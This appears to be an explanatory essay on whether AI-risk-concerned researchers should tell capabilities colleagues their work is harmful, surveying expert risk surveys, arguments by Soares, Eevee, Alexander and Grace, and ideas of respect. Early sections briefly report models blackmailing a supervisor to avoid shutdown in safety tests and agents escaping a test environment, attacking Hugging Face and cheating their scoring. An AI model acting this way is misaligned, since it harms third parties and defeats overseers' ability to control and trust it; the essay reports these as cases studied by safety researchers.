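# Telling AI researchers that their capabilities work may be harmful

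## Who does capabilities research, who objects, and what respect means here

Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) believe that making AI systems more capable puts other people in danger. Many of them share employers, conferences or friends with the people who do that work. So, unlike most critics of an industry, they have to decide whether to tell colleagues in person that their jobs may be harmful, and how to do it decently. People in the field have argued about this since at least 2022, and they disagree about nearly every part of it, including whether the work is harmful.

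### Capabilities research and safety research

Capabilities research aims directly to make AI systems able to do more. A clear example is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. A researcher who finds a better mix of data, or a way for the model to learn more from the same amount of computation, produces a model that is better at almost everything, including tasks the researcher never thought about. Jacob Coxon did this work for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, as Zeteo reported in *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Both are AI laboratories, meaning organisations that train frontier systems (the most capable at a given time).

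Safety research is work aimed directly at keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. In a typical experiment, researchers give a model a job in a fictional company, let it come across a plan to shut it down, and check whether it tries to blackmail the supervisor. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), an article from a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State, mentions reports of models that did try. Researchers learn how a model fails, and the model gains no new abilities.

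Reinforcement learning from human feedback is both safety and capabilities research. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People pick the better of two outputs from a model, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first is then trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Part of the motive was safety, because people can often recognise good behaviour that they cannot write down as a formula. But developers later used the same method to turn text predictors into assistants that follow instructions, including ChatGPT. A capability gain that is a by-product of research with another purpose is usually called capability spillover. Because of it, a person's job title may not show whether their work advances capabilities.

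### What the objectors fear

The gravest fear is loss of control: as companies hand more and more decisions to AI systems that act on their own, a system will pursue an aim its makers never intended, and people will be unable to stop it. The extreme case is human extinction. In a small but much-discussed incident in July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech account of the incident, reports that outside investigators found roughly 700 of about 1,200 agents took part, mostly to learn how the test scored them and to cheat it.

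People can misuse AI to get help with a pathogen, a cyberattack or a propaganda campaign, even if the AI itself never rebels. Other objectors worry about job losses, discrimination, surveillance and widespread false information. Some of them resent the talk of extinction. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argue that speculative scenarios distract society from the harms AI already does.

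In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. Under business as usual, they gave 18 of the risks a greater than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. With pragmatic safeguards, five still exceeded 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and centralised power. The threshold for "catastrophic" was fairly low, since a financial loss of $100 billion was enough, even with no deaths.

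Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reprints a four-part scheme of causes by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside. The organisational failures in it include "organizations suppressing internal concerns about AI risks", which bears directly on what colleagues say to each other.

Whom people object to also depends on which harm they fear. Someone afraid of extinction will worry about a colleague who scales up the next frontier model but may not mind one who automates call centres. Someone worried about unemployment may well have the opposite reaction.

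### Why the two groups know each other

Fear of AI was already present when the laboratories were founded. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI his number one risk for the century in a 2011 interview. OpenAI's founders presented the organization in 2015 as a way to develop the technology for everyone's benefit, and a group that left OpenAI, partly over safety, founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind signed a statement calling for work to reduce "risk of extinction from AI", according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*.

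Money and friendship brought the groups closer. Many safety researchers come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most, and for years its largest funder was the foundation Open Philanthropy. When Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed personal ties. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised the foundation and lived in the same house as its director, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis went on to co-found Anthropic, and Karnofsky later joined the company.

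The conferences overlap too. NeurIPS, one of the main annual meetings in machine learning, takes papers on making models stronger and on making them safe. Anwar, Krueger and colleagues (2024) set up a NeurIPS workshop, *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)*, to get safety researchers talking with fairness and accountability researchers, who worry about AI for other reasons.

Not everyone is comfortable with this. One effective altruist asked on the movement's online forum why they met "so many damned capabilities researchers" at its gatherings. The writer had just talked to someone about their work selling AI, and that person had basically shrugged at any ethical question. It bothered the writer that, as far as they could tell, people in the movement agreed the work was about the worst thing one could do, yet good manners required everyone to treat it as an ordinary job.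 The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar point by comparing the situation to oil companies and climate activists attending the same parties. Four years later, a participant who had argued for more charity conceded that the complainant had been closer to the truth, and added that both of them should first have asked whether anyone could draw a clear line between the two kinds of research.

Capabilities researchers and objectors are also hard to separate into two groups. Coxon was a capabilities researcher until September 2026, when he resigned from Anthropic as an objector. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, then wrote while still employed there that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

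Soon afterwards, the non-profit Palisade Research released interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which SMARTmania summarised. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at two of the three companies, compared humanity's odds to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk at 10% or more, which he finds absurdly high, and said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly lowered it. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Palisade acknowledges that it found the interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented.

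### How much risk AI researchers see

The best source for the views of more ordinary researchers is a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts. Katja Grace has led all four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The latest round collected answers in December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026. The fullest press account of it is *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

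AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. In one question, it asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. With three versions of the question pooled, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

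In 2023 the median had been 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to Kauk, who put the same question to language models and used the human answers for comparison. The median doubled, while the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so even a modest shift in opinion can double the median from 5% to 10%.

The spread of answers matters more than the midpoint for anyone about to talk to a colleague. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the 2024 answers as 1%, 10% and 25%. About a quarter of these researchers therefore put the danger at around 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. Someone who raises the subject with a randomly chosen published AI researcher can't assume either that the researcher agrees or that they consider the danger negligible.

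Seeing a risk also doesn't mean wanting to slow down. When asked what global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% of respondents chose faster, 29% the current speed and 34% slower. Support for "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. In a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, nearly 40% favoured slowing the most advanced systems, though such a small sample is weak evidence. A larger share of AI Impacts' respondents, 72%, wanted more or much more safety research.

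There are good reasons to be cautious about all these figures. Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts wrote to did not reply, and nobody knows whether worried researchers were more likely to reply. Staff at frontier laboratories, the people an objector is most likely to want to talk to, are probably under-represented because their employers publish less and less at the venues the addresses came from. The answers also predate the models and incidents of 2025 and 2026.

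Scientific American criticised how the 2023 round framed the question, and framing does seem to matter. In a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, cited by Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. The two results are compatible, since a person can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry mostly about deepfakes. Even in AI Impacts' own survey, 83% called the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

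People also misreport the number when they repeat it. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns against building superhuman AI, told TVW that the median researcher puts the odds at roughly 10% that AI "kills us all" if development continues. But the survey question covered permanent disempowerment as well as death, and it was not conditional on continued development. Making this kind of mistake in a conversation with an expert, who may well have filled in the survey, hurts the speaker's credibility.

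### Asking, stating, requesting, blaming

"Telling someone that their work may be harmful" covers several acts, and people who argue about whether it is a good idea often have different ones in mind. Philosophers since J. L. Austin have called what a person does in saying something a *speech act*. Four of these acts matter here.

| Act | For example | What the speaker takes on | What would answer it |
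| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asking a question | "What do you expect to happen if your project works?" | A wish to hear the answer | An answer, perhaps one that changes the speaker's mind |
| Stating a belief | "I think work like yours makes a catastrophe more likely." | Having grounds for it | Agreement, or reasons against |
| Requesting that someone stop | "I'd like you to leave that team." | The view that leaving would do some good | Yes, no, or another proposal |
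| Blaming | "You know the danger and you do it anyway." | The view that the person did wrong and has no good excuse | A justification, an excuse or an apology |

A speaker can call a colleague's work harmful without asking the colleague to leave. The speaker might think that somebody equally able would take the job within a month, in which case leaving would achieve little. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if this person stopped.

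Blame requires still more. A colleague who has looked into the risk and honestly puts it at 1% may be badly wrong without being reckless. A speaker who thinks that estimate is badly wrong has grounds to argue with the colleague, but much weaker grounds to condemn them.

In practice, the acts overlap. "How do you sleep at night?" is phrased as a question, but people don't hear it as one. A mild statement of belief can work as a request, or even a threat, when it is made by a senior colleague or in front of a manager. The listener may take a remark as a different act from the one the speaker intended.

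### Two meanings of respect

All four acts, including blame, can be respectful, though this sounds odd until one separates two meanings of "respect". The philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished them in *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977). He used "recognition respect" for giving some fact its proper weight when deciding how to act. In respect for a person, that fact is that they are a person, someone who can weigh reasons and make up their own mind. He used "appraisal respect" for a good opinion of someone's character or of how they carry on some pursuit, which is usually called esteem.

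Esteem comes in degrees, and people gain and lose it by what they do. Skill alone is not enough to secure it. In one of Darwall's examples, an excellent tennis player loses respect as a player because he heckles his opponents and disputes every close call. Recognition respect does not depend on merit. We owe it even to people whose conduct we think is terrible, and it limits how we may treat them.

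A safety researcher can think less of a colleague for training stronger models, say so, and still treat that colleague with full recognition respect. That would mean giving the real reasons, listening to the reply, and leaving the decision to the colleague. Blame presupposes part of this respect, since it makes sense only towards someone who could have weighed the reasons and acted on them. It is easier to fail at recognition respect while being pleasant, for instance by giving a colleague exaggerated figures because they seem likely to persuade.

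Two other participants in the forum discussion show where the distinction gets harder to apply. One resolved to tell capabilities researchers that their work is very harmful and to stay cordial with them, which combines low esteem for the work with recognition of the person. The other would not associate with people who do serious capabilities research. That certainly withdraws esteem, but the participant did not give enough detail to tell whether it also denies recognition. Nobody owes a colleague friendship, and a person can decline a dinner invitation and still hear out the host's arguments at work. Refusing to listen to those arguments because of who makes them would deny recognition.

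## The case for telling researchers plainly

In 2023 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a short post titled *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities*. He called work that pushes the frontier "highly anti-social", wrote that he expects it to help destroy everything he loves, and asked the people doing it to stop.

The request is narrower than its title suggests. Soares addresses people who push the frontier "directly and purposefully for its own sake". He exempts alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend, when their work advances capabilities as a side effect they regret. He also asks people to stop only temporarily. He thinks humanity must eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, but that everyone will die if someone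 builds it before understanding it. In the meantime, he suggests that researchers study why current AI systems perform as well as they do, working with people at other organisations who promise not to use the results to push the frontier too early.

A commenter who was looking for a job asked whether the request covered front-end programming at OpenAI, infrastructure work at a smaller company such as Cohere, or a job at a hedge fund that invests in AI. Another commenter replied that building products on existing models was fine, but that front-end and infrastructure jobs at a company advancing capabilities were not. That is stricter than Soares, whose request applied only to people who personally push the frontier. Two people who endorse the request could therefore tell the same front-end developer different things.

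### Whether everyone will claim the exemption

The commenter M. Y. Zuo asked what the point of the post was. Zuo thought that anyone likely to read it would count themselves among the people who regret their work's occasional side effects, and carry on. Someone replied that many people consider faster progress a benefit, and that they could also come across the post. Soares granted that some people who just want to do capabilities research will talk themselves into calling it alignment. But he wrote that many others do it openly, and that it seemed worth asking them.

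The reply is correct, but it gives Soares less than he needs. People who accept the danger have a strong motive to claim the exemption, while those who consider faster progress a benefit don't need it, because they reject the reason for the request. The request has most force with someone who accepts the danger and works directly on capabilities, but has never connected the danger to their own work. In a March 2023 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Søren Elverlin described meeting one such person at a party, a developer from Anthropic who put the chance of doom at 50%, said he worked on capabilities, and did not seem to Elverlin to have given safety much thought.

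Others would make the exemption harder to claim. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), from Conjecture, an AI company that works on alignment, accepts that circumstances might require someone to speed up AGI, but asks for far stronger evidence than people usually offer. One commenter on Soares's *Request* wanted researchers to measure the spillover by recording how a new method changes a model's general abilities and some safety property, then checking whether the safety property improves without a gain in general abilities. This would give a colleague something concrete to ask about.

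It would not catch everything, though. When the same commenter challenged people to name a real advance that had come from research into the inner workings of models, someone pointed to Hyena Hierarchy, a design that might let models handle much longer texts. "Hyena Hierarchy" cites Anthropic's work on how models copy patterns. Measurements taken when Anthropic did that work would have shown no gain in capabilities, because the possible gain came later, from other people.

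### The size of the harm

Soares says that the work is harmful, but he doesn't argue that people should say so to the individuals who do it. Several effective altruists did argue for that in March 2023. They were replying to *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Eevee, 2023), which asked them not to judge each other's career choices uninvited.

A forum member called Larks compared the situation to drunk driving. If someone told Larks that they planned to drive home drunk, Larks would tell them not to, whether or not they had asked for advice and whatever private justification they had. The argument is roughly this:

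1. If someone's conduct puts others in grave danger, people who see the danger should say so, even unasked.
2. Frontier capabilities research puts others in grave danger.
3. So people who see this should say so to the researchers.

The comparison is a bit too easy, because nearly every drunk driver already knows that drunk driving is dangerous. Jeff Kaufman, another participant, gave examples closer to the case of AI researchers. He imagined planning to breed chickens that need less feed, so that more people could afford meat, or to engineer bird flu to spread between mammals, so that scientists could prepare vaccines. In both examples he means well and disagrees that the work is harmful, but he thought it would still be reasonable for others to try to talk him out of it. He added a list of harmful jobs that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had published in 2015, including tobacco marketing,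 factory farming and weapons research. So the first premise seems to hold even when the person sincerely disagrees, although it is then better to say "you're wrong about this, and here's why" than "don't".

Most of the disagreement is about the second premise, which Larks did not fully accept. Larks thought it quite plausible that effective altruists at these companies do a lot of good, partly because AI will only go well if the people building it come to worry about safety. Larks argued only that if these employees were endangering everyone with no offsetting benefit, it would be absurd to keep quiet.

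If both premises are true, the harm easily outweighs an awkward evening, but its size doesn't resolve the worry that speaking will backfire. Suppose a blunt remark has a 2% chance of moving a colleague into safety research and a 4% chance of making them stop listening to the safety team. If the catastrophe at stake is ten times worse, the possible gain and the possible loss both grow tenfold, and speaking is still a mistake. The speaker needs some idea of how people react, which the drunk-driving comparison doesn't provide.

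### What the person would want to know

A commenter called levin argued from the researcher's side. If nobody criticises the work, the researcher doesn't find out that a friend thinks it is harmful, or that this friend and others may be judging them for it. Someone trying in good faith to do good would want to know both things, so the friend should tell them. The conversation would be uncomfortable, but levin thought that social skill could make it less so.

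Laboratory leaders have signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, so in 2026 hardly anyone who trains models at Anthropic needs a friend to tell them that some people consider the work dangerous. But they may not know that this friend agrees, and a friend's opinion is harder to dismiss than a stranger's.

I think the point about judgement is Levin's strongest, because it doesn't depend on the arguments being new. A person who gets fewer invitations because of their job can't contest a judgement that nobody has told them about. Recognition respect requires giving them the chance to answer it.

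However, Levin's argument appeals to the researcher's own interests, so it gives a friend no reason to raise the subject again once the researcher has said that they know what the friend thinks and would rather not discuss it.

After making this argument, levin felt it would be hypocritical not to act on it, and added a message to any reader working on capabilities at a leading laboratory. levin wrote that they were "probably making us less safe" and could do a lot of good by switching to nearly anything else, especially safety research. levin did not comment on their motives.

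### What the answer reveals

Eevee had asked for kindness towards everyone who tries in good faith to reduce the risk. levin replied that much of the evidence of good faith comes from what people do, so an observer who thinks that someone's work makes the world worse can't take their good faith for granted. The observer should put the argument to them. A sensible answer is a reason to trust them more. A poor answer means that either they are driven by something other than their effect on the world or their judgement is bad, and both are reasons to trust them less. levin thought that people with suspicions about FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was a major donor to effective altruist causes, could have learned a great deal by confronting its staff.

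Because levin wanted answers that "make sense to me", the test could mark researchers down for disagreeing. A researcher who puts the danger at 1% may give an honest answer that makes little sense to someone who puts it at 50%. A fairer test would use criteria both sides can recognise, such as whether the researcher has an estimate at all, can name something that would change it, and has reasons that fit the job they actually do. Elverlin's developer did badly on that last point by his own numbers. Elverlin seems to have found this out by asking polite questions, whereas levin had claimed that open-ended questions would not be enough.

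A good answer can mislead as well. Soares had argued a few days earlier in *Enemies vs Malefactors* (So8res, 2023) that people who harm a community mostly lack conscious malice. He wrote that they tell themselves stories in which what they do is fine, and that they may be sincerely trying to live by the community's values. He recommended watching for patterns of harm and spending much less effort on judging intent. If he is right, someone at FTX could have given a warm, thoughtful and sincere answer while the fraud went on.

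Kaufman replied to Soares that intentions still matter for deciding what to do next, because someone who means well may have missed a consideration and may respond to a warning, while there is little point in warning someone with bad intentions. Soares agreed. So levin's test can help a speaker decide whether another conversation is worth having, but it is a poor way to find out whether the work is harmful.

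### Honesty about a judgement one already acts on

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, went furthest in the exchange. He knew of no career as harmful as working directly on cutting-edge AGI capabilities, and he told people who had chosen it, "I will respect you less if you work in this field." He did not want them to be members in good standing of the effective altruist community unless they had a very good reason or had made some other major contribution. He would still trade with them and might ask for their advice.

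Habryka also wanted people to have conversations in which they say honestly whether they think the other person is causing harm overall. He warned them not to be unpleasant about it or to pressure anyone by implying a social consensus. Set out as an argument, his position is:

1. Some people already trust or welcome a researcher less because of the researcher's work.
2. If they behave as though they think nothing of it, they mislead the researcher.
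3. People shouldn't mislead each other about something this important.
4. So they should either tell the researcher or stop acting on the judgement.

The conclusion leaves a choice, and it applies only to people who act on their judgement. Someone who thinks a colleague's work is harmful but treats the colleague exactly as before can keep quiet without contradicting any of these premises.

The second premise is also open to dispute. Connor Leahy and a co-writer who signs as Gabe take a stricter view of people who privately want AGI progress to stop but publicly support milder policies. They say that hiding a belief in a way that predictably gives others a false one is lying. The most prominent reply was that people don't use the word "lying" that way. Hiding a belief can be misleading, and perhaps dishonest, but it isn't obviously as bad as stating a falsehood, and someone can honestly campaign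 for their second-best policy.

Saying nothing about a colleague's job doesn't usually signal approval, because most people assume that their colleagues keep some opinions to themselves. But congratulating a colleague on a promotion to the pretraining team, and then quietly leaving them off a guest list because of it, does mislead them. Habryka's argument is convincing in cases like this. It doesn't depend on the speaker being right about AI, because someone who acts on a mistaken belief about the danger still owes the colleague an explanation.

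### Courage about content

In 2025, after writing the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares returned to the subject in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, addressed mainly to people who work in AI policy. He thinks many of them talk about a milder worry than the one that keeps them in the field because they expect it to be better received. In his view, this wastes the conversation, confuses the listener, and often sounds fishy.

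Soares uses "courage" to mean naming the problem one actually believes in. A person can do this and still politely tell a senator that he doesn't have to agree. One of Soares's examples of courage is the statement "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." In another, someone says that "nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence" (AI far more capable than any human), but that they are building it anyway because they expect to do it better than the next person. Soares finds this statement courageous, even though he thinks the conduct is perhaps a bit cowardly.

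His bad examples sound more reasonable. One speaker says everyone can agree that it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make bioweapons. Another says that even a very small chance of disaster deserves attention because the consequences would be so huge. Soares objects to the first statement when the speaker is mainly worried about superintelligence, and to the second when the speaker thinks the danger is substantial. The second would be honest from someone who thinks the chance is tiny. Courage in this sense therefore doesn't require a high estimate, and a safety researcher who puts the risk at 5% should say so.

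Soares originally advised people to share their concerns "as if they're obvious and sensible". A commenter replied that contested claims shouldn't be presented that way, because listeners who don't find a claim obvious will wonder whether the speaker takes them for idiots or is an ideologue, and will find it harder to say "actually that's not obvious, why do you think that?" The commenter suggested stating the concern plainly while signalling which parts the listener might reasonably doubt. For instance, it is much easier to accept that AI is a huge deal than that an AI might want to take our stuff. Soares agreed that nobody should condescend or pretend to find something obvious, and he changed the wording.

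This correction matters more with AI researchers than with senators. Soares suggests asking a dismissive listener what they know that the Nobel laureates, laboratory heads and most-cited researchers don't. A capabilities researcher may have a detailed answer, and may work for one of those laboratory heads.

Soares's evidence that candour works comes mostly from people who endorsed the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise and one gave a qualified statement. People they reached through loose personal connections, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, also responded well. Soares also describes a dinner with an elected official, where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. They went no further than a remark about Iran and nuclear material, and the official replied that he himself worried about superintelligence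 wiping everyone out.

None of this is strong evidence about conversations with AI researchers. Soares reports that most people who work in AI declined to comment on the book. The endorsers chose to support it, and nobody was telling them that their own job was the problem. The official at the dinner already shared the fear, so we can learn little from that conversation about how to raise it with someone who doesn't. Even the LessWrong moderator who chose the post for promotion found its argument only moderately convincing and asked for proper research on which rhetoric works with which audience.

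Later events haven't settled the matter. The book reached the New York Times bestseller list, as Yascha Mounk noted when he interviewed Soares. By March 2026, though, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a podcast from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, was asking why the public had moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties.

Drake, who works at Anthropic, was one of the few capabilities researchers in the comments. Drake thinks this work reduces the risk of extinction on balance, but sees about a 25% chance that it is "a horrible mistake". Replying to Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist who wanted people to call AI developers evil, Drake objected to that word but called it "fine and good" to try to convince people that their work is harmful and that they should quit. This is one person's view, and Drake already reads LessWrong and takes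 the danger seriously, so it is weak evidence of how a typical capabilities researcher would react.

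## The case for restraint and good relations

Eevee's March 2023 post describes a party during an effective altruism conference in the San Francisco Bay Area, where Eevee overheard someone tease a friend for working at a large AI safety organisation. The joke was that anyone who works there is "selling out" because the organisation also makes AI more capable. Eevee thought this was mostly harmless but wanted to stop the habit before it spread.

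Eevee gave three reasons for leaving people's career choices alone unless they ask for feedback:

- An outsider rarely knows why someone took a job. They may want the salary, they may believe the company has a good plan, or they may think their own work there helps even if the company as a whole does harm. Eevee's advice is to ask them.
- People respond badly to advice they didn't ask for. Eevee had received plenty of it and found it grating.
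- Nobody knows which strategy for making AI safe will work, so people who are trying in good faith to reduce the risk shouldn't split into camps or ostracise each other.

The post originally mentioned "AI capabilities" people, and many readers took it as a defence of capabilities researchers. Eevee crossed the phrase out and explained that the post was about people who do safety work at large laboratories. Eevee judged capabilities researchers nearly as severely as the critics did, arguing that most machine-learning engineers have plenty of other options, so choosing to advance capabilities "seems morally wrong". Still, Eevee would rather have worried engineers on those teams than unworried ones. Eevee called it "fair game" to tell safety staff that their approach won't work, or that they should consider moving to avoid doing accidental harm, and objected only to telling them that their choice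 of employer shows they aren't serious about safety.

These concessions leave little of the advice against uninvited criticism, as one of the replies pointed out. There is still a good case for asking first. At another party, someone harshly criticized Eevee for saying "I work on AI", before finding out that Eevee didn't work on anything cutting-edge. One question would have prevented that. But once the other person has explained their reasons, the critic can no longer justify keeping quiet by not knowing them. And a particular laboratory job can't be known to be harmless if nobody knows which safety strategy will work.

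### Why the laboratories' goodwill seemed worth keeping

Holding back is easier to justify if good relations make AI safer, as Scott Alexander argued in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (2022), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He compares AI to an imagined fossil fuel industry in which Exxon and Shell do "fossil fuel capabilities", Greenpeace does "fossil fuel safety", and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. Many of his readers ask why AI safety works like this. If AI could end the world and delay is the best hope, they ask, shouldn't people at least "glare a little" at a friend who goes into capabilities research, instead of getting excited about the project?

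Alexander thinks people worried about AI safety mostly shouldn't try to shame AI companies. Such people helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so in 2022 the leading companies were also the ones most likely to listen. A shaming campaign would do the most damage to the companies most responsive to it. If their leaders relented, or their employees "grumbled and quit", the lead would pass to companies like Facebook, whose head, Mark Zuckerberg, had called warnings about existential risk irresponsible. Alexander asks whether we would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to reach it in 2044. He expects that OpenAI would try whatever half-baked safety measures existed by then, even if they took extra time and money.

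He admits that he made up the dates. If the real ones were 2030 and 2060, the extra thirty years might transform safety research, and he would have to reconsider. So the argument depends on how much delay the criticism causes and how much less careful the next company is. It also depends on many people criticising at once, because one researcher leaving OpenAI after a talk with a friend does not give Facebook the lead, while a general custom of disapproving of such researchers might help to.

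Alexander also lists the alliance's benefits. The companies fund good safety teams and give them access to the latest models. They were willing to discuss stopgaps, such as a common policy on publishing dangerous results. Safety research also needs recruits, most of whom will be students, academics and open-source programmers who like AI research. If safety advocates attacked that research, these people might come to see them as Texas oilmen see environmentalists. He calls the argument for "betraying" the companies "pretty slim".

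### Whether asking for caution betrays anyone

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) objects to treating calls for slower progress as "defection" against friends. She argues that capabilities researchers presumably don't want to destroy the world, and many think it might happen, so someone who urges caution is cooperating with them. She also argues that they have no moral right to endanger everybody. Grace asks why "cooperation" should mean that safety people are afraid to say what they want while capabilities people build. If the worry is that the companies will retaliate, she thinks people should call it "we might get punished", not "we shouldn't defect". She adds that calling it defection can itself do harm, just as your partner may reasonably start to mind your evenings with friends if you call each one "cheating on my partner".

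Grace is right about the word, but most of Alexander's argument doesn't depend on it. A safety team that loses access to the newest models is worse off, whether or not it deserved to lose it. Grace's point matters more between friends, who may keep quiet because they think speaking up would be disloyal, even when they have nothing to lose by it.

She concedes that things would be more complicated if the researchers were confident that they wouldn't destroy the world and she merely disagreed. She answers that the median researcher in surveys gave a 5–10% chance of human extinction, and that nobody responsible could be very confident given that. Someone who has thought about it and puts the chance at 1% may not accept this. Asking that person to slow down means asking for a sacrifice, and it is a stretch to describe it as helping them get what they already want.

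Grace also disputes the claim that if the careful slow down, the careless simply win. In one of her toy games, two players each choose whether to build a dangerous technology. Building costs 1 unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed, which costs each player 10. If the world survives and only one player has built, that player takes 10 units from the other. The average results for one player are:

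| | The other builds | The other holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **You build** | −6 | −1 |
| **You hold back** | −10 | 0 |

Each player's best move is to do whatever the other does, unlike in an ordinary arms race, where building is always better. Players who can talk to each other can therefore gain by agreeing to stop.

The result depends on the chance of destruction. With the same payoffs, building is always better when that chance is below 45%, and holding back is always better when it is above 90%. A researcher who puts the danger at 10% would therefore race. But the game counts extinction as a loss of 10 units, the same as being robbed by a rival. If extinction counted as a loss of 100 units, even a 10% risk would make copying the other player the best move again. Grace says the parameters are made up. She argues that people who say "if we slow down, someone worse will win" have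 usually not checked which game they are in.

A more detailed model comes closer to the choice a capabilities researcher faces. Each side divides its effort between capabilities and safety, and half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. In Grace's example, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, plus a 7% chance of locking in something mediocre, and the rival spends everything on capabilities. The best choice is still to spend everything on safety, because bringing the rival halfway to full safety is worth more than the lost chance of finishing first. On this model, a careful researcher who moves to a safety team doesn't just abandon the field to careless people, since they can use the safety research. They may choose not to, an objection that Grace reports from conversations with friends.

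She also reports that convincing people "doesn't seem that hard". Most of her examples are strangers. A makeup artist at Sephora ranted to her about the dangers of advanced AI, a driver in Santiago excitedly agreed with her, and explaining the matter to her therapist went okay, but none of these people had a career in AI to defend. More relevantly, she observes that many people are already intellectually convinced but haven't changed what they do, and that it isn't hard to help them act on their beliefs. But she guesses that the immovable sceptics are concentrated in intellectual circles close to the AI safety community, where a safety researcher's colleagues are likely to be. She describes herself as "pretty non-confident" about all this.

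### How the alliance held up

Alexander's best evidence was the safety teams, and OpenAI's fared badly. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned as one of the two leaders of its Superalignment team, which worked on how to build smarter-than-human AI safely. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his complaint that safety had lost out to "shiny products". The other leader, Ilya Sutskever, left the same month, and OpenAI disbanded the team. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* cites Fortune's reporting that the team never got the computing power the company had promised it. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, estimated that by August nearly half the staff who had once focused on the long-term risks of superpowerful AI had left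 within several months.

This counts against Alexander's claim that the companies fund safety because they like it, but it isn't a clean test of whether restraint works. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, some of whose members had ties to effective altruism, fired Sam Altman, who returned within days. Someone who thinks the safety movement broke the alliance by firing him could see the departures as the punishment Alexander feared. The alliance also lasted longer at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which still employ safety researchers who talk openly about extinction.

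His worry about recruits looks weaker. In March 2023, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and many others publicly called for a six-month moratorium on the next generation of AI systems (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*). Yet most of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey at the end of 2024 wanted more safety research. Public calls to slow down evidently did not turn them against safety, although an open letter is much less personal than a glare from a friend.

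Grace was optimistic about persuasion, but beliefs have changed more than conduct. AI Impacts' respondents saw more danger in 2024 than the year before, yet they were no keener on slowing down than on speeding up. Grace had guessed, without much evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant laboratory leaders would produce "a decent slow-down". Altman signed the statement on extinction in May 2023, but its single sentence contains no request to stop doing anything, and Leike made his complaint when he left a year later. Grace's remark about people who are convinced but haven't changed what they do fits these facts well, though her claim that it isn't hard to help them act fits less well.

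### A movement that drives researchers away

Richard Ngo discussed goodwill in 2023, during a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum about pausing AI. He worked at OpenAI and disclosed this at the top of his comment after another participant asked him to. That participant recalled becoming much more positive about advertising after starting at Google, and slowly more cynical again after leaving.

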